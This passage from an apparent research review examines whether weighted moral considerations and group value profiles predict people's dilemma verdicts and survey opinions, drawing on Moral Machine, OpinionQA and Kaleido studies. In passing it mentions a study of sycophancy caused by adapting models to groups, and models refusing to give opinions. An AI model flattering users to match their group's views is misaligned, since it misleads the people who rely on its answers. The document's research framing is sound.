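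The individual models are probably rough, because each rests on about 14 choices. In a simulation with ten features and 20 invented voters, the fitted models picked the same winner as the voters' true weights 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues also mention a project on distributing donated food, in which many participants answered up to 100 questions and their models predicted roughly 90% of choices. So a linear model of one person can work well with enough data, at least for people who know the subject. However, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging such models can give a minority less than its proportionate share of disputed cases.

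*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) comes closer to a test of country weights. It fitted one model to each of 197 countries and a combined model to 100 choices from every country. It then compared ways of making joint decisions, with the country models as voters. Randomly generated options usually led to very similar preferences across countries, so the researchers had to generate options on which the models' preferences differed. Even then, the combined model picked the same option as a simple vote among the countries in 84% of rounds. None of these comparisons tested the models against choices that players actually made.

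The paper justifies grouping players by country partly by citing Kim and colleagues as evidence that such grouping raises accuracy. But their held-out test didn't compare countries, so it can't support that claim.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) fitted 24 weights for each of 137 countries and used them in simulated elections to compare rules for deciding which options a society should accept. In all 60 elections, at least one of the 100 options had every voter's approval, which again suggests that the countries' weights have much in common.

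None of these studies includes the swap test between countries, so the main claim about group weights is untested on the dataset best suited to it.

Accuracy alone would be a poor measure for such a test, because countries differ mostly in how strong their preferences are. Suppose, with invented figures, that players spare the younger group 78% of the time in one country and 70% in another. Both countries' weights predict that the younger group will be spared, so swapping them leaves accuracy at 78% in the first country. Log loss, however, rises from 0.527 with the first country's own weights to 0.543 with the second's.

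### Language models as a rival method

If a language model could match a country's preferences given only the country's name or language, explicit weights would be mostly unnecessary. Researchers have tried this with the Moral Machine since *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023), which computed AMCEs for models in the same way as for people, but only in English. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to ten languages, on the hypothesis that a model trained on a language's texts would pick up its speakers' preferences.

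In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages. They wrote 460 car dilemmas in English, machine-translated them, and presented the two options in both orders. To prevent refusals, they had each model complete a sentence about whom the car should save. They then calculated how often each model spared humans, women, the young and so on, and compared these percentages with the human data. Very few models matched human preferences overall. The models did about as well in languages with few speakers as in major ones, so a shortage of training text is probably not the main reason.

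Ng and Kasneci asked whether models at least put countries in the right order. They gave four models dilemmas about whom a robot should help first, in the languages of the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. If players in one country had a stronger preference for the young than players in another, the model should also have favored the young more often for that country. Their measure was

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

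Over 864 pairs of countries, τ was 0.086, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The best model, Mistral Large, reached 0.315. On choices between helping many people and helping few, nearly half of the results were identical for all four countries.

Only prompts with examples of the country's tendencies, such as often favoring the larger group, consistently helped. These examples followed the Moral Machine results, so the prompt was close to a weight profile in words. Telling the model which country it was in, or asking it to reason step by step, did not reliably help.

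The rival method's results are weak, but they don't show that explicit weights would do better, because neither study compared the two methods on the same items. Both studies also used models well behind today's best. Ng and Kasneci's included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and Jin and colleagues' were older. A fair comparison would need a current model.

### From visible attributes to open text

Forty-two numbers describe everything a player knows about a car dilemma, so nobody has to work out what is at stake. With a sentence such as "Telling my sister I can't afford her wedding", a scorer has to identify the considerations before anyone can weight them, and it may miss the sister's feelings or treat a half-truth as a plain lie.

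Errors in the scores also distort the weights. With one consideration and a linear regression, random errors shrink the weight to approximately

fitted weight = true weight × signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

If the scorer's honesty scores contain as much noise as signal, the fitted weight on honesty will be half what it should be. If the same scorer rates well-being accurately, the group will seem to care more about well-being, relative to honesty, than it does. The honesty weight shrinks by about the same proportion for every group that judges the same items, so comparing two groups' weights on honesty is safer than comparing one group's weights on honesty and well-being.

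Open text also introduces considerations that nobody planned to test. Ng and Kasneci turned the Moral Machine's age dilemmas into several robot scenarios. In Chinese, 14 of 16 results for care scenarios strongly favored the younger person, but 13 of 16 for public services leaned towards the older one. The care scenario was about comforting a child or a grandparent. The service scenario was about welfare access for a young jobless adult or an older adult with chronic needs, so age came bundled with need. A tester who assigned all of these choices to a single weight on age would get a meaningless average. (These were language models' choices, but people would presumably notice the chronic needs too.)

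Exceptions like the one for children are probably more common in everyday life than at a crossing. A promise made under threat may not bind at all, and taking someone's car isn't theft if they offered it. In such cases a fact about the situation cancels a consideration instead of outweighing it. A good scorer might handle many of these cases by lowering the cancelled consideration's relevance, but it would have to detect them first.

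For these reasons, 75.6% is an optimistic guide to how well weighted considerations would handle equally hard dilemmas in open text.

A tester could also use the Moral Machine data to measure how much accuracy is lost by using the scorer. The tester would write the dilemmas out as text, have the scorer rate each option, fit one set of weights to everyone's choices, and predict choices in the same held-out dilemmas used to test the 22-weight model. If the scored version got 68% right, finding and scoring the considerations would have lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, even before the tester tried to model groups separately.

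## What value profiles predict in opinion surveys

Several studies have tried to predict a group's answers to survey questions from a profile of its values. These questions are closer than car dilemmas to the open text that a consideration scorer has to handle. In each study, a language model receives the profile through a prompt or through training and produces the answer directly, without multiplying fixed scores by weights. The results can therefore show whether a group's values carry information about its opinions, but not whether adding up weighted scores is a good way to use that information. The weighted sum also depends on that link between values and opinions.

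### How ValueFlow builds and tests a profile

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) built value profiles for 22 of OpinionQA's demographic groups and tested whether the profiles helped language models answer as those groups do.

1. They used 5% of the data to build the profiles and kept the rest for testing. If the 5% is spread evenly, each profile rests on about 75 questions.
2. For every answer option, they estimated how strongly it expresses each value, from −10 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support).
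3. For every question, they averaged these numbers across the options, counting each option by the share of the group that chose it. They then multiplied the average by how closely the options' wording relates to the value.
4. They averaged the results over all the questions and rescaled them.
5. They put the profile into a prompt and had a language model answer held-out questions. An answer was correct if it matched the group's most common one.

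Before rescaling, a group's score on value v is therefore the average over questions of

ω_v × Σ_i p_i × I_v(i)

where p_i is the share of the group that chose option i, I_v(i) is how strongly that option expresses v, and ω_v is the closeness of the wording. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of a group picks an answer scoring +5 on security and 40% picks one scoring −3. The average is 1.8, and with a closeness of 0.5 the question contributes 0.9. For a group that splits 40 to 60, it contributes only 0.1.

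These scores describe the values a group expresses in its answers. They aren't fitted weights, because Kim and colleagues didn't search for the numbers that best predict the answers.

The study made separate profiles for Schwartz's values, for duties, for rights and for moral foundations (a list of basic moral concerns, such as care and loyalty). The main baseline was a prompt that only named the group. The table gives accuracy in percent for three open models, with the baseline first and the profile second.

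| Groups defined by | Qwen3 (32B) | Phi-4 (14B) | GLM-4 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 56.7 → 59.7 | 60.3 → 57.2 | 62.5 → 58.7 |
| Education | 58.3 → 60.8 | 57.5 → 56.2 | 58.8 → 56.2 |
| Income | 56.6 → 60.9 | 55.3 → 52.5 | 60.5 → 61.1 |
| Ideology | 54.9 → 55.1 | 58.3 → 59.1 | 59.9 → 58.8 |
| Political party | 51.9 → 53.2 | 52.6 → 55.4 | 59.8 → 58.9 |
| Race | 58.1 → 61.6 | 42.8 → 52.5 | 48.9 → 60.4 |
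| Religion | 57.1 → 59.3 | 44.5 → 57.4 | 57.7 → 58.8 |
| Sex | 58.1 → 61.2 | 52.6 → 54.3 | 51.7 → 58.9 |
| All | 56.6 → 59.1 | 51.2 → 55.7 | 56.8 → 59.1 |

The profiles raised average accuracy by 2.3 to 4.5 points but lowered accuracy in 7 of the 24 comparisons. Accuracy fell for region and education with both Phi-4 and GLM-4.

### Where the gains probably come from

Across the three models, ValueFlow's profiles added an average of 4.0 points for sex, 1.1 for party and nothing for ideology. If the profiles worked by giving the model information about how a group differs from others, they should have helped most with political groups, because Democrats and Republicans disagree far more often than men and women do. In a version of OpinionQA that Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prepared for *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, the two parties had different most common answers on 939 of 1,065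 training questions, and the two sexes on 450, though different answers aren't always opposite ones because many questions have more than two options.

The four largest gains, of 7 to 13 points, all came where naming the group had produced unusually low accuracy, between 42.8% and 51.7%. Those prompts may have been faulty, since Suh and colleagues found that the way a prompt names a group can matter a great deal.

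The models' ability to follow values doesn't explain the gains either. In another of the study's experiments, Phi-4 was among the hardest of ten models to steer towards a value by prompt, and GLM-4 was among the easiest. Yet Phi-4 gained almost twice as much from the profiles as GLM-4 did. Three models are too few to be sure, and the steering experiment used free text instead of survey answers.

A simpler explanation is that any description of a person's values makes a model answer more like a survey respondent and less like a cautious assistant. Giving each group another group's profile, or giving every group the same average profile, would test this. Neither the study's main text nor its appendix on profiles reports such a control. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that a model can respond to a condition in its prompt without faithfully representing the people the condition describes.

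The appendix also says only that the profiles use a 5% split and the rest is held out, not whether all the groups' answers to a question, or to near-repeats of it, stayed on the same side of the split. The risk of answers leaking into the test is fairly small, since a profile reduces dozens of questions to a short list of numbers. The larger limitation is that the profile and the test come from the same polls. A group's score on tradition may reflect its answers about family life and then help predict more answers about family life, which is easier than predicting its view of euthanasia.

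Kim and colleagues report that the overall gains are statistically significant, with t-statistics of 16 to 20. These are probably too high if they were calculated as though every prediction were independent, because the same questions recur across groups. Few of OpinionQA's questions ask for a moral judgment, so the accuracies are mostly for predictions of other opinions.

A value profile in a prompt doesn't work like a set of weights. When Kim and colleagues prompted models with two similar values, the effects combined roughly in proportion to the requested strengths, but with two opposed values, the models tended to favor one over the other. With five values of mixed strengths, the one marked as strongly held dominated the response, and most of the rejected values weakened instead of turning negative. The models followed the requested strengths least well when values conflicted, which is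 when group weights matter most.

### Modular Pluralism on US and international surveys

The study's other baseline was Modular Pluralism, an older system that uses no value profiles. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) trained six small language models for it on news and social media from the political left, center and right. When the system answers an OpinionQA question as a given group, each of these community models writes a comment. A larger model then picks the comment that best reflects the group and uses it to answer the question.

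The system matched the group's most common answer 50.8% of the time with LLaMA2-13B as the larger model and 56.4% with ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5). The best alternatives reached 45.6% and 53.1%, respectively. Averaged over the two models, the gain was largest for political party, at about 6 points, which makes sense because the community models were trained on political text. For ChatGPT, a prompt that named the group scored 48.9%, worse than a plain prompt. But the prompt also asked for diverse values and perspectives, which fits poorly with answering as one group.

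For GlobalOpinionQA, the larger model answers each question six times, once with each comment, and the system averages the answer probabilities. Feng and colleagues compared these averages with each country's survey answers using Jensen-Shannon distance, where a lower distance means a closer match. The table shows results for the base models, which have not been trained as assistants, because they came closer to the human answers.

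| Country | LLaMA2-13B, country named | LLaMA2-13B, Modular Pluralism | davinci-002, country named | davinci-002, Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.268 | 0.217 | 0.288 | 0.237 |
| France | 0.306 | 0.257 | 0.300 | 0.267 |
| Germany | 0.305 | 0.255 | 0.303 | 0.265 |
| Japan | 0.354 | 0.283 | 0.321 | 0.283 |
| India | 0.309 | 0.254 | 0.390 | 0.254 |
| Argentina | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.325 | 0.268 |
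| Nigeria | 0.260 | 0.296 | 0.323 | 0.266 |
| Overall average | 0.317 | 0.274 | 0.335 | 0.274 |

With LLaMA2-13B, the distance fell more for Japan than for the United States. The community models had learned mainly from American and other Western sources, so knowledge of Japanese opinion is unlikely to explain the difference. Averaging six predictions also makes a model less overconfident, which can bring it closer to any divided population. On OpinionQA, the system raised the entropy of ChatGPT's answers (how evenly it spreads its probabilities) from 0.40 to 0.71 but left the base model's entropy almost unchanged. Reduced overconfidence is therefore a better explanation for the assistant version than for the versions in the table.

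Feng and colleagues also found that adding a community model trained on descriptions of Asian cultures reduced the distance for Asian countries by an average of 5.2%, and adding an African one reduced it for African countries by an average of 6.7%. The distance changed little for other countries, so the content of the community text seems to matter, though only slightly.

### A values task without human groups

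In Value Kaleidoscope, another of Modular Pluralism's tests, the system receives a situation and a single value and must classify whether the value supports the situation, opposes it, or could do either. Modular Pluralism scored 73.0% with ChatGPT, compared with 65.9% for the best baseline.

The correct answers are GPT-4's labels from ValuePrism. The task does not involve demographic groups, weighing one value against another, or reaching an overall verdict.

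### Why the ValueFlow rerun scored lower

When Kim and colleagues ran Modular Pluralism on OpinionQA themselves, it scored 39.3% with Qwen3, 43.2% with Phi-4 and 47.7% with GLM-4. These scores are lower than the original ones, even though the larger models are newer. They are also 8 to 17 points lower than the scores from simply naming the group.

The ValueFlow study doesn't explain the drop. The rerun may have used different community models, sampled different items or read off the answers differently. The choice of community models can matter a great deal, since Feng and colleagues found that replacing the political ones with ones for world cultures lowered accuracy on OpinionQA. Comments from small, old models may also have misled a larger model that would have done better alone, but Feng and colleagues' finding that the largest LLaMA2 model improved the most counts against this explanation.

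Whatever the cause, ValueFlow's lead of 11 to 20 points over this baseline is poor evidence for value profiles. Comparing ValueFlow with naming the group is much more informative.

### Predicting answers from a values questionnaire

*From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023) avoided one of ValueFlow's problems by taking its profiles from a separate questionnaire. Respondents to the European Social Survey complete a short version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and answer questions about politics and daily life. Kang and colleagues used the value scores of 54,763 people to make 128 profiles, 28 for countries and 100 for clusters of people with similar values.

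They then trained a separate copy of LLaMA-7B, a small early model, for each profile, using arguments labeled with the values they express. If a profile scored at least 3 out of 6 on every value in an argument, the copy learned to say it would make that argument. Otherwise, it learned to say it wouldn't. A second exercise taught it to rate how well arguments matched its profile.

Each copy then answered 123 other survey questions about trust, well-being, politics and democracy. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average squared error was 0.099, compared with 0.137 for the untrained model when its prompt contained the profile and a definition of each value. ChatGPT's error with the same prompt was 0.169, partly because it often refused to give opinions. But the trained copies did worse than ChatGPT on politics (0.139 against 0.106) and worse than the untrained model on democracy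 (0.140 against 0.072).

A squared error of 0.099 means that predictions typically miss by about 0.31, or three points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the groups' average answers all lay between 0.2 and 0.8, a program that always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of at most 0.09. Kang and colleagues don't compare their models with such a program, with a prompt that only names the country, or with models trained on another group's profile. Their results show that training conveys a profile to this model better than prompting does, but not how much the profile reveals about a group's opinions.

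The study also reports predicting people's behavior with an error of 0.071. Here, the models answered whether they would act as described in 500 everyday scenarios, each linked to one value. The study compared these answers with the profile's own score on that value, not with anything members of the group had done or said. The untrained model did almost as well, with an error of 0.073.

### Value personas and the World Values Survey

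*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that values predict opinions. It uses the ten World Values Survey items from which a well-known map of cultures is built. The map places societies on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression.

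Abels and colleagues turned each sampled respondent's ten answers into short sentences beginning with "You". They gave this persona to a language model and had it answer a different survey question as that person would. They then averaged the model's answers over many personas to predict the country's average answer. They tested 12 models on 35 questions in 10 countries, nine of them chosen for their extreme positions on the map, and measured the gap between the predicted and actual averages.

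For most combinations of model and country, the value personas predicted survey answers better than both prompts that named the country and personas based on demographic facts such as age and education. They helped most in countries that appear less in training data, such as Ghana, and least in countries that models already predicted well, such as the United Kingdom.

Abels and colleagues also tested the effect of adding nationality to a persona. It made a large difference to the demographic personas but only a modest one to the value personas, so the value sentences must already have carried much of the information that distinguishes one country from another. ValueFlow's results leave that in doubt. Swapping personas between countries, for example using Ghanaian personas to predict Swedish answers, would still be a useful check.

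Only four of the 35 questions ask for explicit moral verdicts: whether cheating on taxes, taking a bribe, divorce and suicide can be justified. The ten items in the personas also include moral verdicts, such as whether homosexuality can be justified. Predicting a person's view of divorce from their view of homosexuality is a sensible way to predict survey answers, but it doesn't derive a verdict from the weight that person gives to tradition or freedom.

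Abels and colleagues estimated how much each of the ten items contributed to accuracy in each country, and some items helped in one country and hurt in another. The index of postmaterialism, which measures whether people put freedom and participation ahead of economic and physical security, improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico. This difference between countries is awkward for a weighted sum with shared scores. A smaller weight could keep the index from worsening predictions for Colombia, but if the value bears on different questions there, or bears on them differently, the scores would have to change too. The language models may also have misread what the answer means in Colombia, which would be a fault in the models rather than in the idea of shared scores.

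The same method won't work on GlobalOpinionQA because it has only country averages. A tester could still give each country a single profile, but no published study seems to have predicted the dataset's answers that way.

### The nearest thing to a swap test

Zhao and colleagues did compare groups with each other, although their models learned from survey answers instead of values. They mainly wanted to know whether adapting a model to a group makes it more likely to flatter users. They adapted four small open models to 13 US groups using OpinionQA. They split the data by question, with 1,065 questions for training and 265 for testing, so no group's answers to the test questions appeared in training.

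They then took the test questions on which the groups' most common answers differed. For each, they counted how often a model picked its own group's answer and how often it picked another group's.

| Method | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Naming the group in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Training on the group's most common answers | 37.7% | 30.3% |
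| Training on those answers in contrast with the others | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Training by contrast raised the first figure by 11.5 points and slightly lowered the second. If the models had only learned to give popular answers, both figures would have risen. The gap was statistically significant in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and group type, and it was widest for political groups.

A model can learn from a group's answers to some survey questions what sets that group apart on others. Naming the group produced a gap of only about two points. The contrast method, however, used 13,500 to 28,170 training pairs per group and produced a whole adapted model with no readable weights. We don't yet know how much of the 12.7-point gap a short value profile could recover.

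### Which study tests what

A full test of group weights needs scores that stay the same for every group, weights fitted to each group's verdicts, moral items held out from the fitting, and a swap of weights between groups. The table includes the survey studies and the closest studies of dilemmas. None of them has all four parts, and no other published study seems to.

| Study | Same scores for every group | Fitted group weights | Held-out moral items | Swapped profiles |
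|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido's sum, Sorensen and colleagues | Yes | No, equal weights | Yes | No |
| Moral Machine models, Agrawal and colleagues | Yes, visible facts | No, one profile for everyone | Yes | No |
| Moral Machine model, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Yes, features set by hand | Yes, but one group at a time | Yes | No |
| Over and Greenberg | Yes | No, one profile per person | Yes | No |
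| PluriHarms, Li and colleagues | Yes | No, one per person and one for everyone | Yes, ratings of harm | No |
| ValueFlow, Kim and colleagues | No, a model reads the profile | No, averages of the values in answers | Few moral items | No |
| Modular Pluralism, Feng and colleagues | No | No, community models | Few moral items | No, but added community models |
| Kang and colleagues | No, separately trained models | No, questionnaire scores | No, other opinions | No |
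| Abels and colleagues | No, a model reads the persona | No, respondents' own answers | Yes, 4 of 35 questions | No, but removed nationality |
| Zhao and colleagues | No, separately trained models | No, training on answers | Few moral items | Yes, as a comparison between groups |

Over and Greenberg's data would need the least extra work, because they already include fixed scores, fitted weights and a measure of how conservative each person is. A tester could hold out the scenarios on which liberals and conservatives differ, fit one profile to each group using the remaining scenarios, and then swap the profiles.

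## Checking whether the scores carry one population's perspective

Weights can only enlarge, shrink or cancel the scores they multiply. If members of some group, B, would score an action's considerations differently from the scorer, new weights can make up for some differences but not others.

### What reweighting can repair

Let s_k(a) be the fixed score (relevance times valence) of consideration k on action a, and s_Bk(a) the score that B's members would give. Reweighting works perfectly if the second is always the same multiple of the first, so that s_Bk(a) = c_k × s_k(a) for every action. Then

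Σ_k w_k × s_Bk(a) = Σ_k (w_k × c_k) × s_k(a)

Suppose the scorer gives tradition +0.3 for marrying in a church and +0.2 for cooking a grandmother's recipe, while B's members would give it +0.6 and +0.4. Doubling B's weight on tradition removes the difference, but the verdicts can't show whether B cares more about tradition than other groups do or sees more of it at stake.

Weights can't make up for a consideration that the scorer never lists. Suppose it lists the father's health (+0.6) and rest for the family (+0.5) for both "Moving my father into a care home" and "Moving my father into a clinic for a month". Most of B's members approve of the clinic but condemn the care home, because they believe that children should live with their aging parents. The two actions have identical scores, so any profile will give them the same verdict and get one of them wrong.

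A related consideration can sometimes stand in for the missing one. If the scorer also lists family closeness, at −0.5 for the care home and −0.1 for the clinic, and the other two weights are 1, then any weight on closeness between 2.2 and 11 produces both of B's verdicts. But the same weight also applies to actions where nobody's parents need care. For "Missing a cousin's wedding for a job interview", with career at +0.8 and family closeness at −0.5, a weight of 3 on closeness gives a total of −0.7, which means disapproval, even if B's members wouldn't mind.

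In the third kind of difference, the scorer and a group disagree about whether a consideration counts for or against an action, but only in some situations. Suppose the scorer gives respect +0.8 for "Standing up when a teacher enters" and +0.4 for "Correcting a teacher's mistake in front of the class", on the view that frankness treats the teacher as an equal. B's members agree about standing up but find the public correction disrespectful, and would score it −0.6. The only other consideration for the correction is accuracy, at +0.5, so positive weights always yield approval. A negative weight on respect could produce B's disapproval, but it would also make respect a reason against standing up. Here too, a separate consideration such as deference to elders could stand in for B's idea of respect, if the scorer listed it.

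### How a perspective gets into Kaleido

Many of the situations that visitors typed into the Delphi demo look like attempts to test a machine. The largest cluster in ValuePrism contains 732 situations about stealing bread to relieve hunger. Others concern killing bears, killing or saving mosquitoes, and the trolley problem. A language model then discarded entries that it classed as unrelated to morality. If it discarded a situation involving a rule about food or dress, for example, Kaleido was not trained on that situation.

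GPT-4's lists probably matter more. Sorensen and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for any values that people might hold, including opposing ones, and found matches for 97.5% of the rights they extracted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They had no similar checklist for duties. Labeling the direction of each consideration also takes judgment. For "Marrying a woman with a nice personality", GPT-4 labeled autonomy as supporting the marriage and the duty to family as depending on context. In a community where parents choose the spouse, people might well think that the family's wishes settle the matter and that autonomy is the doubtful consideration.

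*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared morals that people had written for stories with those generated by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4. GPT-4o expressed the values most common in the human morals, such as security and benevolence, even more often than people did, and it underrepresented rarer ones, such as power, achievement and hedonism. This tendency would be a problem in a scorer, and if GPT-4 shared it, Kaleido's training would have reinforced it. Kaleido's developers also tuned the relevance cut-off to reproduce GPT-4's lists, so the system tends to drop whatever GPT-4 seldom listed.

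Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether Kaleido produces far-fetched considerations. They wrote ten plainly bad actions, such as genocide, and ten plainly good ones, and the system produced nothing in favor of the bad actions or against the good ones. This is some evidence that it doesn't contrive reasons. But they chose actions for which they could think of no reasonable opposing consideration, so the test can't reveal reasons that they overlooked and the system also failed to produce.

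The third route is language. ValuePrism is in English, so a concept with no short English name has to go under the nearest label. Translating the prompts may not fix this. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in six languages. On a set of dilemmas with verdicts collected separately from speakers of each language, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi (on a scale where 1 is perfect). The best model's explanations were mostly utilitarian in every language except Hindi, though another language model classified the explanations and an expert checked only 40 of them. Switching languages therefore changed the models' verdicts but did not reliably make them reflect the moral outlook of the people who speak the language.

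### What Kaleido's annotators agreed with

Sorensen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's lists suit some groups better than others. They recruited about 613 people in the United States through CloudResearch, a service that can target demographic groups, and tried to reach marginalized groups in particular. The demographic tables add up to only 468 people. The annotators saw 683 considerations for 100 situations, each with GPT-4's explanation, and gave 31,000 answers. They marked whether they personally agreed with each consideration and whether the list left out their perspective.

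On average, annotators agreed with 81% of the claims and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. The researchers compared both rates across eight characteristics, including race, politics and religion. They ran two kinds of test on each rate for each characteristic, for a total of 32 tests. Two results fell below the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05. Men reported missing perspectives more often than other people (p = 0.021), and straight people reported them less often than others (p = 0.029). Chance alone should produce one or two such results in 32 tests. Correcting for the number of tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0016, and neither result meets it.

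This doesn't show that the groups agree with each other. Liberals and conservatives could each reject a fifth of the claims without rejecting any of the same ones, and their average rates would be identical. The widest political gaps do run in both directions:

| Situation | Claim | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding a fugitive in 1851 Pennsylvania | There is a duty to protect life, even a fugitive's | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
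| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia | It infringes the right to life if the weapons kill civilians | 19 of 19 | 9 of 14 |
| Giving people things for free | It may undermine personal responsibility | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
| Hugging someone | There may be a duty to follow social norms | 13 of 22 | 13 of 13 |

These gaps are only weak evidence of real disagreement, because they are among the widest found across 683 claims. A gap as wide as the one about the fugitive should occur by chance about once in 400 comparisons, so one or two would probably appear even if liberals and conservatives held the same views.

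The study could also have missed real differences between the averages. It included three Hindus and two Muslims, far too few to draw conclusions about either group. Liberals agreed with 82.6% of claims and conservatives with 80.0%, but the reported standard errors imply a margin of error of about 14 points either way on that difference. The true margin is probably narrower, because the standard errors are the size expected if each person had given a single yes-or-no answer, and each person gave about 50.

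The question is another limitation, because it combined relevance, valence and personal opinion. Only 8% of annotators agreed that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord. The others may have thought that gratitude was irrelevant, that it didn't call for a tip, or that the explanation was silly. The answers therefore can't provide a set of relevance and valence scores for each group.

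The 30% figure for missing perspectives is far above the 0.35% of cases in which crowdworkers suggested a missing consideration during the earlier quality check. People may find more to add when asked about their own opinions. But many who reported a missing perspective didn't say what it was, and others gave answers such as "do what is correct", so the share of useful additions is smaller than 30%.

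Two other checks compared Kaleido's scores directly with human answers. For each of about 700 considerations, the researchers collected 18 judgments of whether it was relevant. Across five sizes of the model, the correlation between Kaleido's relevance score and the share of people who answered "relevant" was 0.25 to 0.31. At best, the score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in that share. Kaleido may be better at rejecting irrelevant considerations, but the test included few of them, because GPT-4 had listed all the considerations and people apparently found nearly all of them relevant. However, the weighted sum uses relevance mainly to rank considerations that have already passed the filter, and the score is a poor guide for ranking them.

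The valence labels did much better. Annotators approved 92% of the main model's labels and 93% of GPT-4's own. But a typical list has eight considerations, and if errors are independent, annotators would approve all eight labels about 51% of the time. A high overall approval rate can also hide a minority who often disagree. If nine annotators in ten approved 98% of the labels and the tenth approved 38%, the overall rate would still be 92%. Sorensen and colleagues don't report approval by group.

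### Evidence from other scorers

Scores also depend on which language model produces them. In the ValueFlow study, Kim and colleagues had several models rate 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values on a scale from −10 to 10, based on how strongly each text opposed or supported the value. They also had the models rank texts against each other and converted the rankings to the same scale.

| Measure | Direct ratings | Rankings |
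|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the sign flipped between models | 48% | 29% |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score for a text | 7.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Average change when the prompt was paraphrased | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Agreement with human labels on direction | 82.5% | 86.8% |

These are disagreements between models, not between groups of people, and some of the flips may be tiny changes around zero. Still, a tester who uses direct ratings could get quite different scores by choosing another model. Rankings are more stable, but they have no natural zero. A model can rank one lie as worse for honesty than another without showing whether honesty counts against either, so people would still need to judge where opposition turns into support.

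Models can also agree with each other and still differ consistently from the public. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of possible wrongs, which a nationally representative US sample had already rated from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. The gap was widest for loyalty, which covers cases such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than the smaller ones.

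The comparison uses one human sample and models from 2025 or earlier. It also can't separate the effect of scores from that of weights, since a model that judges the disloyal employee leniently may score the joke low on disloyalty or give disloyalty little weight. Changing the weights could correct a bias that is the same in every case, but not scores that miss loyalty in some cases and capture it in others.

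*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of Delphi and GPT-4 with those of 612 volunteers from many countries, who rated how acceptable 300 everyday actions were. The researchers correlated each group's average ratings with the models' verdicts. The table shows some of the groups, classified by where people had lived longest.

| Group | Number of ratings | Correlation with Delphi | Correlation with GPT-4 |
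|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Delphi's judgments correlated more strongly with those of college-educated people (0.66) than with those of people with less than a high school education (0.46). Its highest correlation was with people from Baltic countries, so it was not simply a model of English-speaking opinion, although the Baltic figure rests on only 140 ratings. Delphi gives overall verdicts, so a poor match could come from how it balances considerations rather than which ones it includes.

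### Evidence that cultures share valuations

The best evidence that moral valuations are shared across cultures comes from Cohen, Quinlan and Liu (2023), in *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*. They used American students' valuations to predict the choices of British and Chinese students, and attributed the cultural difference in choices to a bias against acting.

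In earlier research, US undergraduates valued people in social roles such as a nun, a soldier or a thief relative to a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. The spread of answers gives each role a distribution of values. In the new experiments, participants learned that one person or group was about to die and could be saved only by sacrificing another. The model assumes that evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a boundary. The more two value distributions overlap, the slower and less consistent the choice should be. The evidence can also start closer to one boundary, which represents a bias towards doing nothing or towards acting.

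| Experiment | People analyzed | Fit without bias (R²) | Fit with bias (R²) | Shift towards doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, one person against another | 32 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 10% |
| UK, groups of different sizes | 58 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 4% |
| China, groups of different sizes | 39 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 57% |

The fit stayed high when Cohen and colleagues fitted the model to part of the data and tested it on the rest, with an average R² of 0.82 to 0.89. For the second experiment, that figure is for the model without bias, which they preferred because it is simpler. In the Chinese data, adding a single number for bias raised the fit from 0.32 to 0.93 without any change to the American valuations. In a weighted sum, the bias would correspond roughly to a group's constant, so shared scores and weights might be enough if each group had its own threshold for acting.

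The experiments show less about fixed scores than the fit suggests. Only the valuations came from Americans, and the researchers refitted the model's other parameters, such as the distance between the boundaries, for each experiment. The R² values also describe averages over many pairs of roles with similar overlap. The roles ranged from terrorists and rapists to astronauts and orphans, so many pairs were easy, and a few cultural reversals among the closer pairs might barely affect the averages.

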